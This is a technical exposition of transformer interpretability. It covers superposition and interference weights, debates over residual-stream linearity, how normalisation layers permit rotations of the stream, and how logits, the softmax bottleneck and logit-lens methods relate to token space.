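A set of more than 768 directions cannot be a basis of the space, because a basis gives every vector exactly one set of coordinates. If three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a plane, the vector (1, 1) could mean that the first two are active or that only the third is. Methods that search for features in superposition, such as sparse autoencoders, resolve the ambiguity by assuming that few features are active at once, which here favours the second interpretation. No choice of M removes superposition,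 because any M provides only 768 axes.

We can work out how much overlap is unavoidable. Suppose n features share d dimensions. Let W be the d × n matrix whose columns write the features, and R the n × d matrix whose rows read them. Entry (i, j) of RW is the reading for feature i when only feature j is active, at strength 1. Ideally RW would be the identity matrix, but it has rank at most d, whereas the n × n identity has rank n. If every feature registers at full strength, the diagonal of RW sums to n. The squared entries of a matrix with rank at most d must then sum to at least n²/d, so the root-mean-square of the off-diagonal entries is at least

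√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For three features in a plane, this minimum is ½. Three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another achieve it if each arrow also serves as the reading row for its own feature. Each row then gives 1 for its own feature and −½ for either of the others. For 36,864 features in 768 dimensions, the minimum is about 0.036. If 100 other features are active and their errors have random signs, the total error is typically about 0.36, but with 800 active it would be as large as the signal. Superposition therefore adds little error as long as few features are active at a time. The minimum is the same in every basis, because changing R to RM⁻¹ and W to MW leaves RW unchanged.

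### Interference weights

Superposition affects weights as well as activations. In the miniature example, the third column of the virtual weights, (1, 2), is the sum of the first two, (2, 1) and (−1, 1). No choice of W_in² could change this, because the third neuron writes the sum of what the other two write. The first two columns therefore determine the third, whether or not the resulting connection is useful.

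Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such connections in a trained transformer. They define interference weights as those that connect interpretable components through the low-dimensional residual stream but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream, four heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every path is an exact product of matrices. Since single neurons are hard to interpret, they approximated the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the layer's output from 4,096 rarely active features. They then multiplied 2.9 million parameters out into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

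These cannot all be independent. For instance, W_U W_E has about 16.8 million entries here, but the two matrices that produce it have only 2.1 million between them.

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove the weight, so a negative value means that the model predicts better without it. For a weight w that leads directly to a logit, effectiveness is

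½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the strength of the source, p is the probability of the target token and E is the average over the data. A weight can therefore be large and still have almost no effect, if p is close to zero whenever the source is active.

This happened when the model had to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" led to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight could only raise the loss. Other paths suppressed "utions" so strongly that the weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Both ends of this connection are vocabulary items, so the example doesn't depend on how good the transcoder's features are.

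Some large weights were helpful. For example, a feature that responded to Chinese text had its largest weights on tokens that occur in Chinese text. Across the model, however, helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes, so size alone is a poor guide to what the model uses.

Effectiveness was a better guide. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful one. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of virtual weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. The full model's loss was 3.38, against 8.32 for uniform guessing.)

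Even so, 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 weights had positive average helpfulness, and correcting for statistical noise still left tens of percent. Tens of percent of 331 million weights is far more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. The helpfulness was unevenly spread, though, and keeping an estimated 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total if we ignore how removals interact. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of components would give a sparser picture. They studied a single one-layer model whose loss was still falling when training stopped, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. However, the rank limit that causes interference applies to any model with a narrow stream.

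### Is the stream linear in a useful sense?

Researchers often cite the linearity of the stream to justify methods such as the logit lens and steering. The logit lens applies W_U to the stream partway through the model to see which tokens score highest. Steering adds a fixed vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt accepts that the layers' outputs are added together but argues that the stream is not linear in anything researchers can make much use of.

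Suppose we add a vector v to the stream after some layer. Every later layer then receives a different input, and the final stream changes from x to

x + v + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + …,

where the Δs are the changes in the later outputs. The sum by itself doesn't make the Δs small, or proportional to v. For example, let the next layer be a single ReLU neuron that reads with the row (2, −1) and writes (0, 1), and let the stream be (0, 3). The neuron's input is −3, so it writes nothing. If we add v = (1, 0), its input is −1, it still writes nothing, and the result changes by exactly v. If we add 2v, its input is 1 and the result is (2, 4), a change of (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). Doubling the intervention did not double its effect.

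Hewitt also remarks that any network is linear in his sense, because even without skip connections each state is a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. This is true, but skip connections keep v in the sum as a separate term, so the virtual weights give its direct effect on every later layer's input, again apart from normalisation. Without skip connections, v can reach a distant layer only through the nonlinear layers in between. Hewitt objects to treating the direct effect as the total effect, and the two are indeed different.

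His argument about writing rests on a formula that doesn't fit GPT-2. He gives the MLP layer as Norm(W_2 σ(W_1 x)), with W_1 and W_2 for W_in and W_out and σ for the activation function, and concludes that its contribution is not even linear in the neurons' activations. Pre-norm models normalise the layer's input, as GPT-2's code does and as *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) specifies for its own baseline. In these models the contribution is exactly W_out times the activations, plus a bias, so doubling a neuron's activation doubles what it writes. His point would hold for a model that normalises each layer's output before adding it. (His printed sum also omits the embedding, and his MLP layer comes before attention, but neither affects the argument.)

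A layer's first step in reading the residual stream is linear, but that doesn't make the whole layer linear. The layer ignores any direction orthogonal to all the rows of the matrices it reads with. This fact is uninformative when the rows span the whole stream, as may well be the case for an MLP layer, whose W_in has four times as many rows as the stream has dimensions. But a GPT-2 small head must ignore some directions, because it reads with three matrices of 64 rows each, and 192 rows cannot span 768 dimensions.

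How close a trained MLP layer is to linear varies by layer and by model. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted the best linear map plus a constant from the inputs to the outputs of each MLP layer in three small models, then measured how much of the output variance it explained on held-out text. In GPT-2 small, it explained 99.6% of the variance for the third layer but only 22% for the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but a different pattern of linearity across its layers. Replacing the second MLP layer with its linear fit raised GPT-2's perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by 1.1 and Pythia's by 63.

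Two models with the same activation function differed greatly, which supports Hewitt's advice not to infer linear behaviour from the architecture. The result also shows that training sometimes produces layers that are almost linear on ordinary text. A few outputs with very large variance can dominate the percentages, so they need some caution. They are also calculated from normalised inputs, and they are weak evidence of how a layer responds to a steering vector that moves the stream outside its usual range.

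Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* describes a different kind of linearity. For any given input, he constructs a linear system that reproduces the model's predicted output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. This is possible even though the model is nonlinear. ReLU, for example, multiplies 3 by 1 and −3 by 0, so once we know the input we can replace the function with a fixed multiplier. But the multiplier may change when the input does, so an equivalent system for one text doesn't by itself predict what happens after an intervention.

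### Does the architecture explain why linear methods work?

Despite these objections, simple linear methods often recover meaningful information from the stream. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture makes this necessary. They note that transformers pass information on through linear maps, W_OV in each head and W_U at the end, and claim that a feature that goes through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context.

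Their theorem concerns "communicable" features. A feature f is communicable if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and some fixed weighted sum of the map's outputs recovers its value. For W_U, this means that some vector φ and function g satisfy φᵀ W_U x = g(f) in every context. If we define w = W_Uᵀ φ, the condition becomes w · x = g(f). Contexts with the same value of f therefore have the same w · x, so their vectors x can differ only in directions orthogonal to w.

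The definition already contains most of the conclusion, because a feature that one fixed linear readout recovers in every context is linearly readable by assumption. The theorem doesn't explain why so many features of interest to people meet this condition. Its assumptions also omit the final normalisation, although Saurez and colleagues say the assumptions fit GPT-2 and LLaMA, which both have it. In addition, w is used to read the stream, whereas steering needs a vector to add to it. Turning one into the other requires an inner product, which an arbitrary M does not preserve.

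An experiment by Saurez and colleagues gives their argument some support. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the same hidden states) reached only about 20%, where guessing would give 1%. In some other runs, the embeddings formed a circle, as in earlier work on modular arithmetic, and the linear probe also succeeded. A nonlinear readout therefore lets the model store answers in a form that a linear probe cannot reliably decode, so the usual linear readout plausibly constrains the last layer. Hewitt would not dispute this, since he accepts that a model's predictions are log-linear in its last layer. The disagreement is about earlier layers, where a feature's effects depend largely on attention scores and activation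 functions. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not cover features that work through such nonlinear steps.

They also tested whether the vector for a word such as "France" points in the direction of the corresponding feature, by using these vectors to classify descriptions that don't contain the word. With the best attention head for each task, Llama 3 8B classified 84% of animal descriptions correctly among six classes, while GPT-2 small classified 25% correctly, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. GPT-2 small reached 88% at identifying languages, however. Both models have the linear maps that the theorem requires, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference. A small model may not have learned the answers, and GPT-2 small scored only 35% on the animals when its text predictions were used to choose the class.

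Training is the other candidate explanation. Saurez and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2024), who attribute linear representations to the next-token objective and gradient descent's tendency to favour certain solutions. Hewitt similarly suggests that residual connections make it easier to learn functions in which additive changes carry through to later layers.

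## Normalisation layers and the rotations they permit

GPT-2 small's 25 normalisation layers rule out most of the invertible matrices M that an engineer could otherwise apply to the residual stream, but they permit all rotations and reflections.

### Two formulas, four steps

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, the design that GPT-2 uses. For a vector x with d coordinates, it computes the mean μ = (1/d) Σ x_i and the standard deviation σ = √((1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)²), and returns

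LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i (x_i − μ) / σ + b_i.

Each normalisation layer has its own trained gains g_i and biases b_i. Ba and colleagues applied the formula to the summed inputs to a layer's neurons, mainly in recurrent networks, whereas GPT-2 applies it to a copy of the residual stream.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling did the useful work and that models could do without subtracting the mean. Their RMSNorm is

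RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ x_i²).

In a recurrent network for English–German translation, RMSNorm came within 0.2 points of LayerNorm's quality score on both test sets and cut the time per training step by about 25%. Open models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm.

The standard deviation is the root mean square of the entries after their mean is subtracted. LayerNorm therefore has four steps: subtract the mean, divide by the root mean square, multiply by the gains and add the biases. RMSNorm uses only the second and third. The substitution test has a different result for each step.

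### Dividing by the root mean square

Let n(x) = x / RMS(x). For x = (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5 ≈ 3.54, so n(x) ≈ (0.85, 1.13). A quarter turn anticlockwise sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which has the same root mean square, so the output becomes (−1.13, 0.85). This is the original output rotated by the same quarter turn, so the next matrix can undo the rotation.

Now let M double the first coordinate. M passes only if some matrix B satisfies n(Mx) = B n(x) for every x. M sends (5, 0) to (10, 0), which also normalises to (1.41, 0), and it leaves (0, 5) unchanged, so B would have to be the identity. But M sends (3, 4) to (6, 4), and these normalise to different vectors, (0.85, 1.13) and (1.18, 0.78), so no B satisfies the equation for every x.

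The same reasoning covers every other matrix. All outputs of n have length √d, so B must preserve lengths, which makes it a rotation or reflection. B must also turn each x to the direction of Mx, so M must be a scalar multiple of B. Software usually adds a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Rotations still pass exactly because they don't change the quantity under the square root, but rescaling the whole stream passes only approximately.

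*DOTResize* (2025), a method for making models narrower, needs more general matrices than this restriction allows, so it splits M into two factors. The first is a rotation or reflection that acts before the normalisation, and the second acts after it. The normalisation layer therefore still receives only a rotated or reflected vector.

Normalisation therefore gives feature space a geometry that the linear maps alone don't provide. Every permitted change of basis preserves right angles between vectors in the stream and the ratios of their lengths. This geometry doesn't privilege any axis, because a rotation can carry any direction to any other.

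### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the mean is a linear step with matrix C = I − (1/d) 11ᵀ, where 1 is the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). For example, it sends (3, 4) to (−0.5, 0.5) and (3, 3) to (0, 0). Molina (2023) explains in *Traveling Words* that this step projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector.

A quarter turn applied before this step fails the test. It sends (3, 3) to (−3, 3), whose mean is already zero, so C leaves it unchanged. But C sends the original (3, 3) to zero, and no matrix can turn zero into (−3, 3). Since C removes the component along the all-ones direction, a permitted matrix must map the all-ones vector to a multiple of itself. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm without gains, does not commute with every rotation.

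Breaking the rule has a large effect in a trained model. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* reports that flipping the signs of GPT-2's coordinates independently, with matching changes to the weights, shifted the logits by 105.8. Permitted relabellings of the coordinates in seven other models shifted their logits by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error.

We can remove the restriction by subtracting the mean from each component's output before adding it to the stream. Suppose two components write (1, 3) and (2, 1), which add up to (3, 4). Centring them separately gives (−1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), which add up to (−0.5, 0.5). Centring (3, 4) gives the same result. So if we multiply each matrix that writes to the stream, and each bias that a layer adds to it, by C on the left, the stream always has mean zero. The subtraction inside LayerNorm then does nothing,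 and LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm with a bias.

After this change, even rotations that move the all-ones vector pass the test. That vector was special only because the stream's component along it had no effect on the layers' output. GPT-2 small's layers depend on the other 767 dimensions of the stream, and the architecture treats all axes among them alike. One could rotate the unused direction onto the last coordinate, delete that coordinate, and adjust the reading matrices and ε slightly to correct for the different root mean square. The model would then compute the same thing with a 767-dimensional stream.

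### Gains and biases

Each gain multiplies one coordinate, which might seem to single out the axes. But the next operation on the normalised copy is always multiplication by a reading matrix. Let G be the diagonal matrix with the gains on its diagonal. A layer that reads with W computes

W(G n(x) + b) = (WG) n(x) + Wb,

so WG can replace W, and Wb can join the bias that the projection adds anyway. Interpretability researchers call this folding.

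For example, if the normalised vector is (0.85, 1.13), the gains are (2, 1) and the reading row is (1, 1), the layer computes 2·0.85 + 1.13 = 2.83. Multiplying the gains into the row gives the folded row (2, 1), which produces the same result without separate gains. If we rotate the stream and the folded row by a quarter turn, the normalised vector becomes (−1.13, 0.85) and the folded row becomes (−1, 2). The result is still 1.13 + 2·0.85 = 2.83.

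Mean subtraction cannot move into the reading matrices in this way, because the division comes between them and depends on the centred vector.

The smaller group that remains when the gains stay separate is the relevant one for transferring a list of numbered coordinates from one checkpoint to another. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* checks whether real models meet its condition that every pair of coordinates differs in its gains in at least one normalisation layer. In five public checkpoints of Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama models, some single normalisation layers had groups of coordinates with identical gains, up to 345 of them, but no two coordinates had the same gains in every layer, so all five meet the condition. For LayerNorm the group is smaller still, consisting of reorderings and a single sign flip of all coordinates together. An engineer can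 still apply other rotations without folding the gains, by replacing W with W G Rᵀ G⁻¹, provided no gain is zero.

Gains could still influence which coordinates a model uses during training, a possibility that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested by replacing LayerNorm.

### The rotation theorem and the recipe

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, put these steps together and proved that a transformer with RMSNorm computes the same function after any rotation or reflection of its stream. They call this property computational invariance. Let R be an orthogonal 768 × 768 matrix. In the notation for GPT-2 small, the complete set of replacements is as follows:

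| Part of the model | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Writing matrices W_E, W_P, W_O, W_out | RCW for each matrix W |
| Biases that layers add to the stream | RC times the bias |
| Reading matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in, W_U | W G Rᵀ for each matrix W, with G from the normalisation layer just before it |
| Biases of the reading projections | the old bias plus Wb, with the old W |
| LayerNorm | division by the root mean square alone |

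For a model with RMSNorm, the centring matrix C and the bias b drop out. GPT-2 has to store W_E and W_U separately afterwards, because centring changes W_E and the final gains change W_U. It also needs a bias on the logits to account for the bias in the last normalisation layer.

The proof adds one step to the earlier argument for a shared M. After centring and folding, dividing the rotated stream Rx by its root mean square gives R n(x). Each reading matrix W is replaced by WRᵀ, which computes WRᵀR n(x) = W n(x), so attention patterns and neuron activations don't change. It therefore doesn't matter that softmax and GELU don't commute with rotations.

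*ARO* tests the result on a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters, measuring the largest change in the predicted next-token distribution. With RMSNorm and one shared rotation, the distribution is essentially unchanged, but using a separate random rotation for each matrix changes it significantly.

When they replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm without moving the mean subtraction, the change was still very small, and they suggest that one can often ignore it in practice. The sign-flip result for GPT-2 is a reason for caution. In a vector with independent random coordinates, the all-ones direction holds on average only 1/d of the squared length, so an untrained model loses little when LayerNorm removes the wrong direction, but a trained model's activations may be spread less evenly, so it could lose more.

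Since any rotation is allowed, an engineer can choose a useful one. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream so that its coordinates followed the directions of greatest variation, then deleted the coordinates that varied least. These directions differed from layer to layer, so they used a different rotation for each layer and added a conversion matrix to each skip connection. Only the deletion introduces error, since the rotation is exact. Deleting a quarter of the coordinates raised the perplexity of Llama 2 70B on Wikipedia text from 3.32 to 4.60. When they instead deleted the weight columns or rows with the smallest norm, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. *QuaRot* (2024) also uses the freedom to choose a rotation, but for low-precision inference.

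Theus and colleagues point out that the new space can have more dimensions than the old one. A matrix with more rows than columns also preserves lengths and angles if its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An engineer can place a 768-dimensional stream inside a 1,024-dimensional one and keep the same function, after correcting for the constant factor by which the root mean square changes. This means the function does not determine the number of stored coordinates either.

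### Points on a sphere

Dividing by the root mean square puts every vector on a sphere of radius √d, about 27.7 for GPT-2 small. With LayerNorm, this sphere lies in the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector. The gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid and the biases move its centre, as Molina describes. Folding moves the stretching into the reading matrices, so the layers receive points on the original sphere.

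In a pre-norm model, only the normalised copies lie on the sphere, while the stream itself can have any length. The longer the stream, the less an output of a given size changes its direction. If a layer writes a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the stream turns by about 11 degrees if its length is 5, but only about 1 degree if its length is 50. Later layers therefore have to write larger outputs to turn a longer stream by the same angle.

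Normalising onto the sphere also makes the strength a layer reads for one feature depend on the strengths of the others. Suppose the two coordinates of (3, 4) are the strengths of two features. A layer reads the first feature as 3/3.54 = 0.85. If the second feature grows from 4 to 12, the root mean square rises to 8.75 and the layer reads the first as 0.34, although its strength in the stream is still 3. The drop comes from the divisor that all features share, not from the interference that superposition causes, because the two directions are perpendicular.

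Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, studied what this means for attention. Some heads appear to need only one kind of information. For example, a head that attends to the previous token could rely entirely on the part of the stream that encodes position. Menary and colleagues use the term semantic subspace for an independent part of the stream that can fully determine a head's attention in this way. Suppose the stream is x = x_pos + x_type + x_prev, where the terms encode the position, the token itself and the token before it. Even if a matrix isolates position perfectly, the head receives a multiple of

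x_pos / |x_pos + x_type + x_prev|,

which changes with the other two terms unless the length of the whole sum is constant. They prove that heads can use such subspaces independently only if each part has a constant length and different parts are at right angles. Each subspace must then be a sphere and loses one degree of freedom. Both conditions concern lengths and angles, so they hold or fail regardless of how we rotate the model. But a model cannot meet them for more features than it has dimensions.

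Changes in length affect queries and keys differently. Doubling a query doubles all its scores, which makes the attention pattern sharper but doesn't change which position scores highest. But each key comes from a different position and has its own divisor. If two keys score 10 and 9.5 and the second becomes 6% longer, its score rises to 10.07 and it overtakes the first. Menary and colleagues call it "circuit collapse" when such noise makes a head that concentrates on one token switch to another.

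They looked for these effects in small transformers trained on addition. In the pre-norm model, 90% of the lengths of attended vectors lay within 20% of the typical value for their head, after weighting by attention and excluding the opening token. This fits the prediction that training keeps lengths similar, though it doesn't show that the model stores information on perpendicular spheres. They then added noise to the lengths of queries, keys and values. About 1% of the concentrated attention patterns switched to a different token when the noise reached 11%, and two variants of the model reached the same rate at 7.5% and 5.5%. Adding 1% noise in all layers at once reduced accuracy by about 10% or more, mostly through heads that spread their attention over several tokens.

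For comparison, Menary and colleagues trained a model that normalises queries, keys and values after the reading matrices instead of normalising the stream before them. In theory this makes independent subspaces easier to use. The two models did about equally well on familiar problems, where pre-norm got 91.4% of tokens correct and the alternative 91.0%. But on the most complex unfamiliar problems, pre-norm scored 66.7% and the alternative only 46.8%. Removing the constraint did not help this model generalise, so the constraint may be less harmful than the theory suggests, or even useful. Menary and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the interference and did not observe it occurring naturally, and they studied only small models on one task.

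### Where the normalisation layer stands

The rotation recipe needs a reading matrix directly after the gains. Pre-norm models have one, but two other arrangements do not:

| Placement | Update | What follows the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | x ← x + layer(norm(x)) | a reading matrix |
| Post-norm | x ← norm(x + layer(x)) | the next layer and the skip connection |
| Output norm | x ← x + norm(layer(x)) | the addition to the stream |

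In a post-norm model, the gains rescale the running sum. Folding them into the next reading matrix gives the next layer the right input, but the skip connection still carries the stream without its gains. RMSNorm with equal gains permits every rotation. If all the gains differ, it permits only reordering and sign flips of the coordinates, unless the engineer adds a full matrix after the normalisation. Gains on a layer's output restrict rotations in the same way, because the layer adds the result to the stream without another matrix in between. In these two designs, gains can therefore give feature space a privileged basis, which pre-norm gains do not.

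The pseudocode in *SliceGPT* normalises the running sum after each addition, as a post-norm model does. The theorem assumes RMSNorm without gains, so it still holds for this pseudocode, but folding the gains would not be exact. *QuaRot* explicitly makes the required assumption that the model is pre-norm and its gains have already been folded.

Model builders adopted pre-norm for reasons unrelated to rotations. According to Molina's summary, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that pre-norm reduces the gradients of the MLP weights and limits how fast the stream grows with depth. This makes training more stable and removes the need for a warm-up period with a low learning rate.

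## Token space: one-hot inputs, logits and the vocabulary axes

Rotating the residual stream need not change the model's output, because the matrices on either side of it can absorb the rotation. Token space lies at the two ends of the model and has a matrix on only one side, so a rotation there can't be absorbed in the same way. The tokeniser comes before W_E, and only a softmax comes after W_U, producing the probabilities the user receives.

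### Why nobody can rotate the vocabulary

At the input, the basis can only be changed by permuting the vocabulary. Algebraically, any invertible 50,257 × 50,257 matrix M would preserve the embedding, since (W_E M⁻¹)(Mt) = W_E t. But the tokeniser supplies only a token's number, which is equivalent to a one-hot vector t, and there are no earlier weights to turn t into Mt. M must therefore send one-hot vectors to one-hot vectors, so it can only renumber the tokens, with the columns of W_E reordered to match.

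At the output, the softmax treats each coordinate as the score of one particular token. For example, logits of (2, 0) for two tokens give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Rotating these logits by 45 degrees turns them into (1.41, 1.41), and the probabilities become ½ and ½. The logits (0, 0) also give ½ and ½, and the rotation leaves them unchanged. The rotation therefore makes two different predictions identical, so no later step could recover the originals from the probabilities. Training also depends on the axes, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next.

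### Adding a constant to every logit

The softmax does ignore one direction. If we add the same number c to every logit, each exponential is multiplied by e^c, and so is their sum:

e^(z_i + c) / Σ_j e^(z_j + c) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Softmax turns the logits (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) into the same probabilities, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, so the all-ones direction of logit space carries no information. This is consistent with 50,257 probabilities that sum to 1 containing only 50,256 independent numbers. Scaling the logits does change the probabilities, and doubling (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

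W_U has a weight symmetry that is not a change of basis. Let u_i be the row of W_U for token i, so that the token's logit is u_i · x. If we add the same vector r to all 50,257 rows, every logit changes by r · x, and the softmax probabilities stay the same. This symmetry holds even in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. Adding r to every row also adds r to every token's embedding, but we can cancel this by subtracting r from every position vector.

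So the direction of a single row u_i depends partly on an arbitrary choice. That choice doesn't affect the difference u_i − u_j, whose dot product with x is the log of the ratio of token i's probability to token j's. Researchers who use single rows need a convention, such as first subtracting the mean of all rows.

### A model with no layers

The simplest model that maps input tokens to logits has only an embedding and an unembedding. If we leave out position vectors and normalisation, its logits are W_U W_E t. Since t is one-hot, the logits after token j are column j of the matrix W_U W_E, so the whole model is a 50,257 by 50,257 table.

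Such a model uses only the current token, so, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021, it can at best approximate bigram statistics, which describe how often each token follows the current one. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat" and "sat", and that in ten occurrences "the" is followed once by "the", eight times by "cat" and once by "sat". The ideal column for "the" contains the logarithms of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, or −2.30, −0.22 and −2.30. Adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change the softmax output, so we can add 2.30 to each and get (0, 2.08, 0), which works equally well.

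The full table has about 2.5 billion entries, but separate matrices W_U and W_E together contain only about 77 million numbers. The model therefore has to compress the table, and tokens with similar successors get similar embeddings. Elhage and colleagues note a parallel with early word embeddings, many of which are also compressed tables of log-likelihoods.

Despite its name, the unembedding W_U should not undo the embedding W_E. If W_U W_E were the identity, the model's top prediction after any token would be that same token. The product could not be the identity anyway, since its rank is at most 768.

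When W_U = W_Eᵀ, as in GPT-2, the zero-layer model is considerably worse. The entries for "Obama" after "Barack" and for "Barack" after "Obama" are then both the dot product of the two embeddings, so the model cannot set them independently. The entry for a token after itself is the squared length of its embedding. If all embeddings had the same length, that would be the largest entry in every column, and the model would always predict that the current token repeats. In a full-sized model with shared matrices, the layers have to counteract this.

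In larger transformers, the other layers account for much of the bigram statistics, and the direct path W_U W_E contributes some of the rest.

### At most 768 dimensions of logits

The logits W_U x are combinations of the 768 columns of W_U, so they lie in a subspace of the 50,257-dimensional token space with at most 768 dimensions. With LayerNorm the limit is 767, and the bias in the last normalisation layer shifts the subspace by a constant vector. The logits therefore satisfy at least 49,489 independent linear relations for any input text.

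If a model has three tokens and a one-dimensional stream with value x, and the rows of W_U are 1, 0 and −1, then the logits are (x, 0, −x). The second logit is always halfway between the other two, so the model can make the first or third token the most likely, but the second can at best tie with them. The same happens in any number of dimensions if a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, because its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest of them.

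This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, restricts complete distributions more than it restricts the top few tokens. If 768 tokens have linearly independent rows, then, apart from normalisation, the model can give them any combination of logits, but those logits determine the other 49,489. For most texts, nearly all of those other tokens are very unlikely, and their exact probabilities matter little.

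An outsider who knew the logits for every possible text still could not determine W_U uniquely, because W_U x = (W_U M⁻¹)(Mx) for every invertible M. The outsider could, however, find the subspace of token space that the logits span, and its dimension. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this on OpenAI's models ada and babbage in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They recovered W_U up to a change of basis and found that the feature spaces had 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, respectively.

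*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) also accounts for the final normalisation, which puts x on a sphere. W_U maps this sphere to an ellipsoid in token space whose shape differs between models. In principle, knowing the ellipsoid narrows the unknown M to a rotation or reflection, because any other matrix would deform the sphere. Further outputs could not determine which rotation it is, because rotated versions of a pre-norm model produce identical outputs.

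### One direction for every token

Each row u_i of W_U is a vector in feature space, so W_U defines 50,257 directions there. These are far too many to form a basis, but each has a definite meaning because moving the final normalised stream along u_i raises the logit of token i.

These directions are not axes. If we rotate the stream by R, each u_i becomes Ru_i, and its dot product with the stream vector x is unchanged: (Ru_i) · (Rx) = u_i · x. The coordinates of the direction for "Paris" depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, but its angle to x is fixed once we choose a convention for the vector that all rows may share. Feature space can therefore have no privileged basis and still contain a set of directions with a special role.

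u_i has that role at the end of the model, so its definition doesn't establish whether a vector that points along it after the third layer has anything to do with token i.

### Reading inner vectors as words

In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and W_U to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2's later layers, the highest-scoring tokens often resemble the model's final prediction.

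*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) extended the idea from activations to weights. A neuron's column w of W_out is a vector in feature space, so W_U w gives a score for how much the neuron promotes each token when it is active. The same approach gives token-to-token tables for attention heads. Two models with the same tokeniser share the axes of token space, even if their axes in feature space are unrelated. Dar and colleagues used these shared axes to match the weights of separately trained models, and to build a classifier in one model from the weights of a classifier trained in another.

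Both methods have the advantage that rotating the model doesn't change the result. But they always produce a ranked list of tokens, even for a vector unrelated to words, and they assume that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer. In a model with W_U = W_Eᵀ, the lens applied before the first layer tends to return the current token, for the same reason that the zero-layer model tends to repeat it.

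Belrose and colleagues responded in 2023 with the tuned lens, which trains a separate linear map plus a constant for each layer, so that the translated stream predicts the model's final output. This makes early layers more readable, but the training rewards picking up any information that correlates with the output, whether or not the model uses it at that layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared these methods on prompts where the model has to work out an intermediate step that it doesn't write down. It found that the tuned lens tended to skip this step and show the final answer. The plain logit lens was more useful for revealing the step, though it was unreliable in early layers.

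### Does the model avoid the vocabulary directions for a reason?

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) argues that keeping away from the vocabulary directions serves a function in the early and middle layers. The logit lens may find little there for this reason, or simply because those layers have not computed an answer yet. Oskin trained nine models of GPT-2 small's width and depth on about 8.9 billion tokens, and based most of his analysis on the five that trained successfully. He applied the final normalisation and W_U to each layer's output, then measured the angle between the result and the model's final logits.

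Attention outputs were at 75–96° to the final logits in every layer. MLP outputs stayed near 85° for most of the model's depth, then turned towards the final logits over the last four layers, reaching about 55°. The token that the model finally predicted moved into first place under the logit lens and stayed there only from late in the model, typically around layer 9.2. For 39% of positions, this didn't happen until the last layer.

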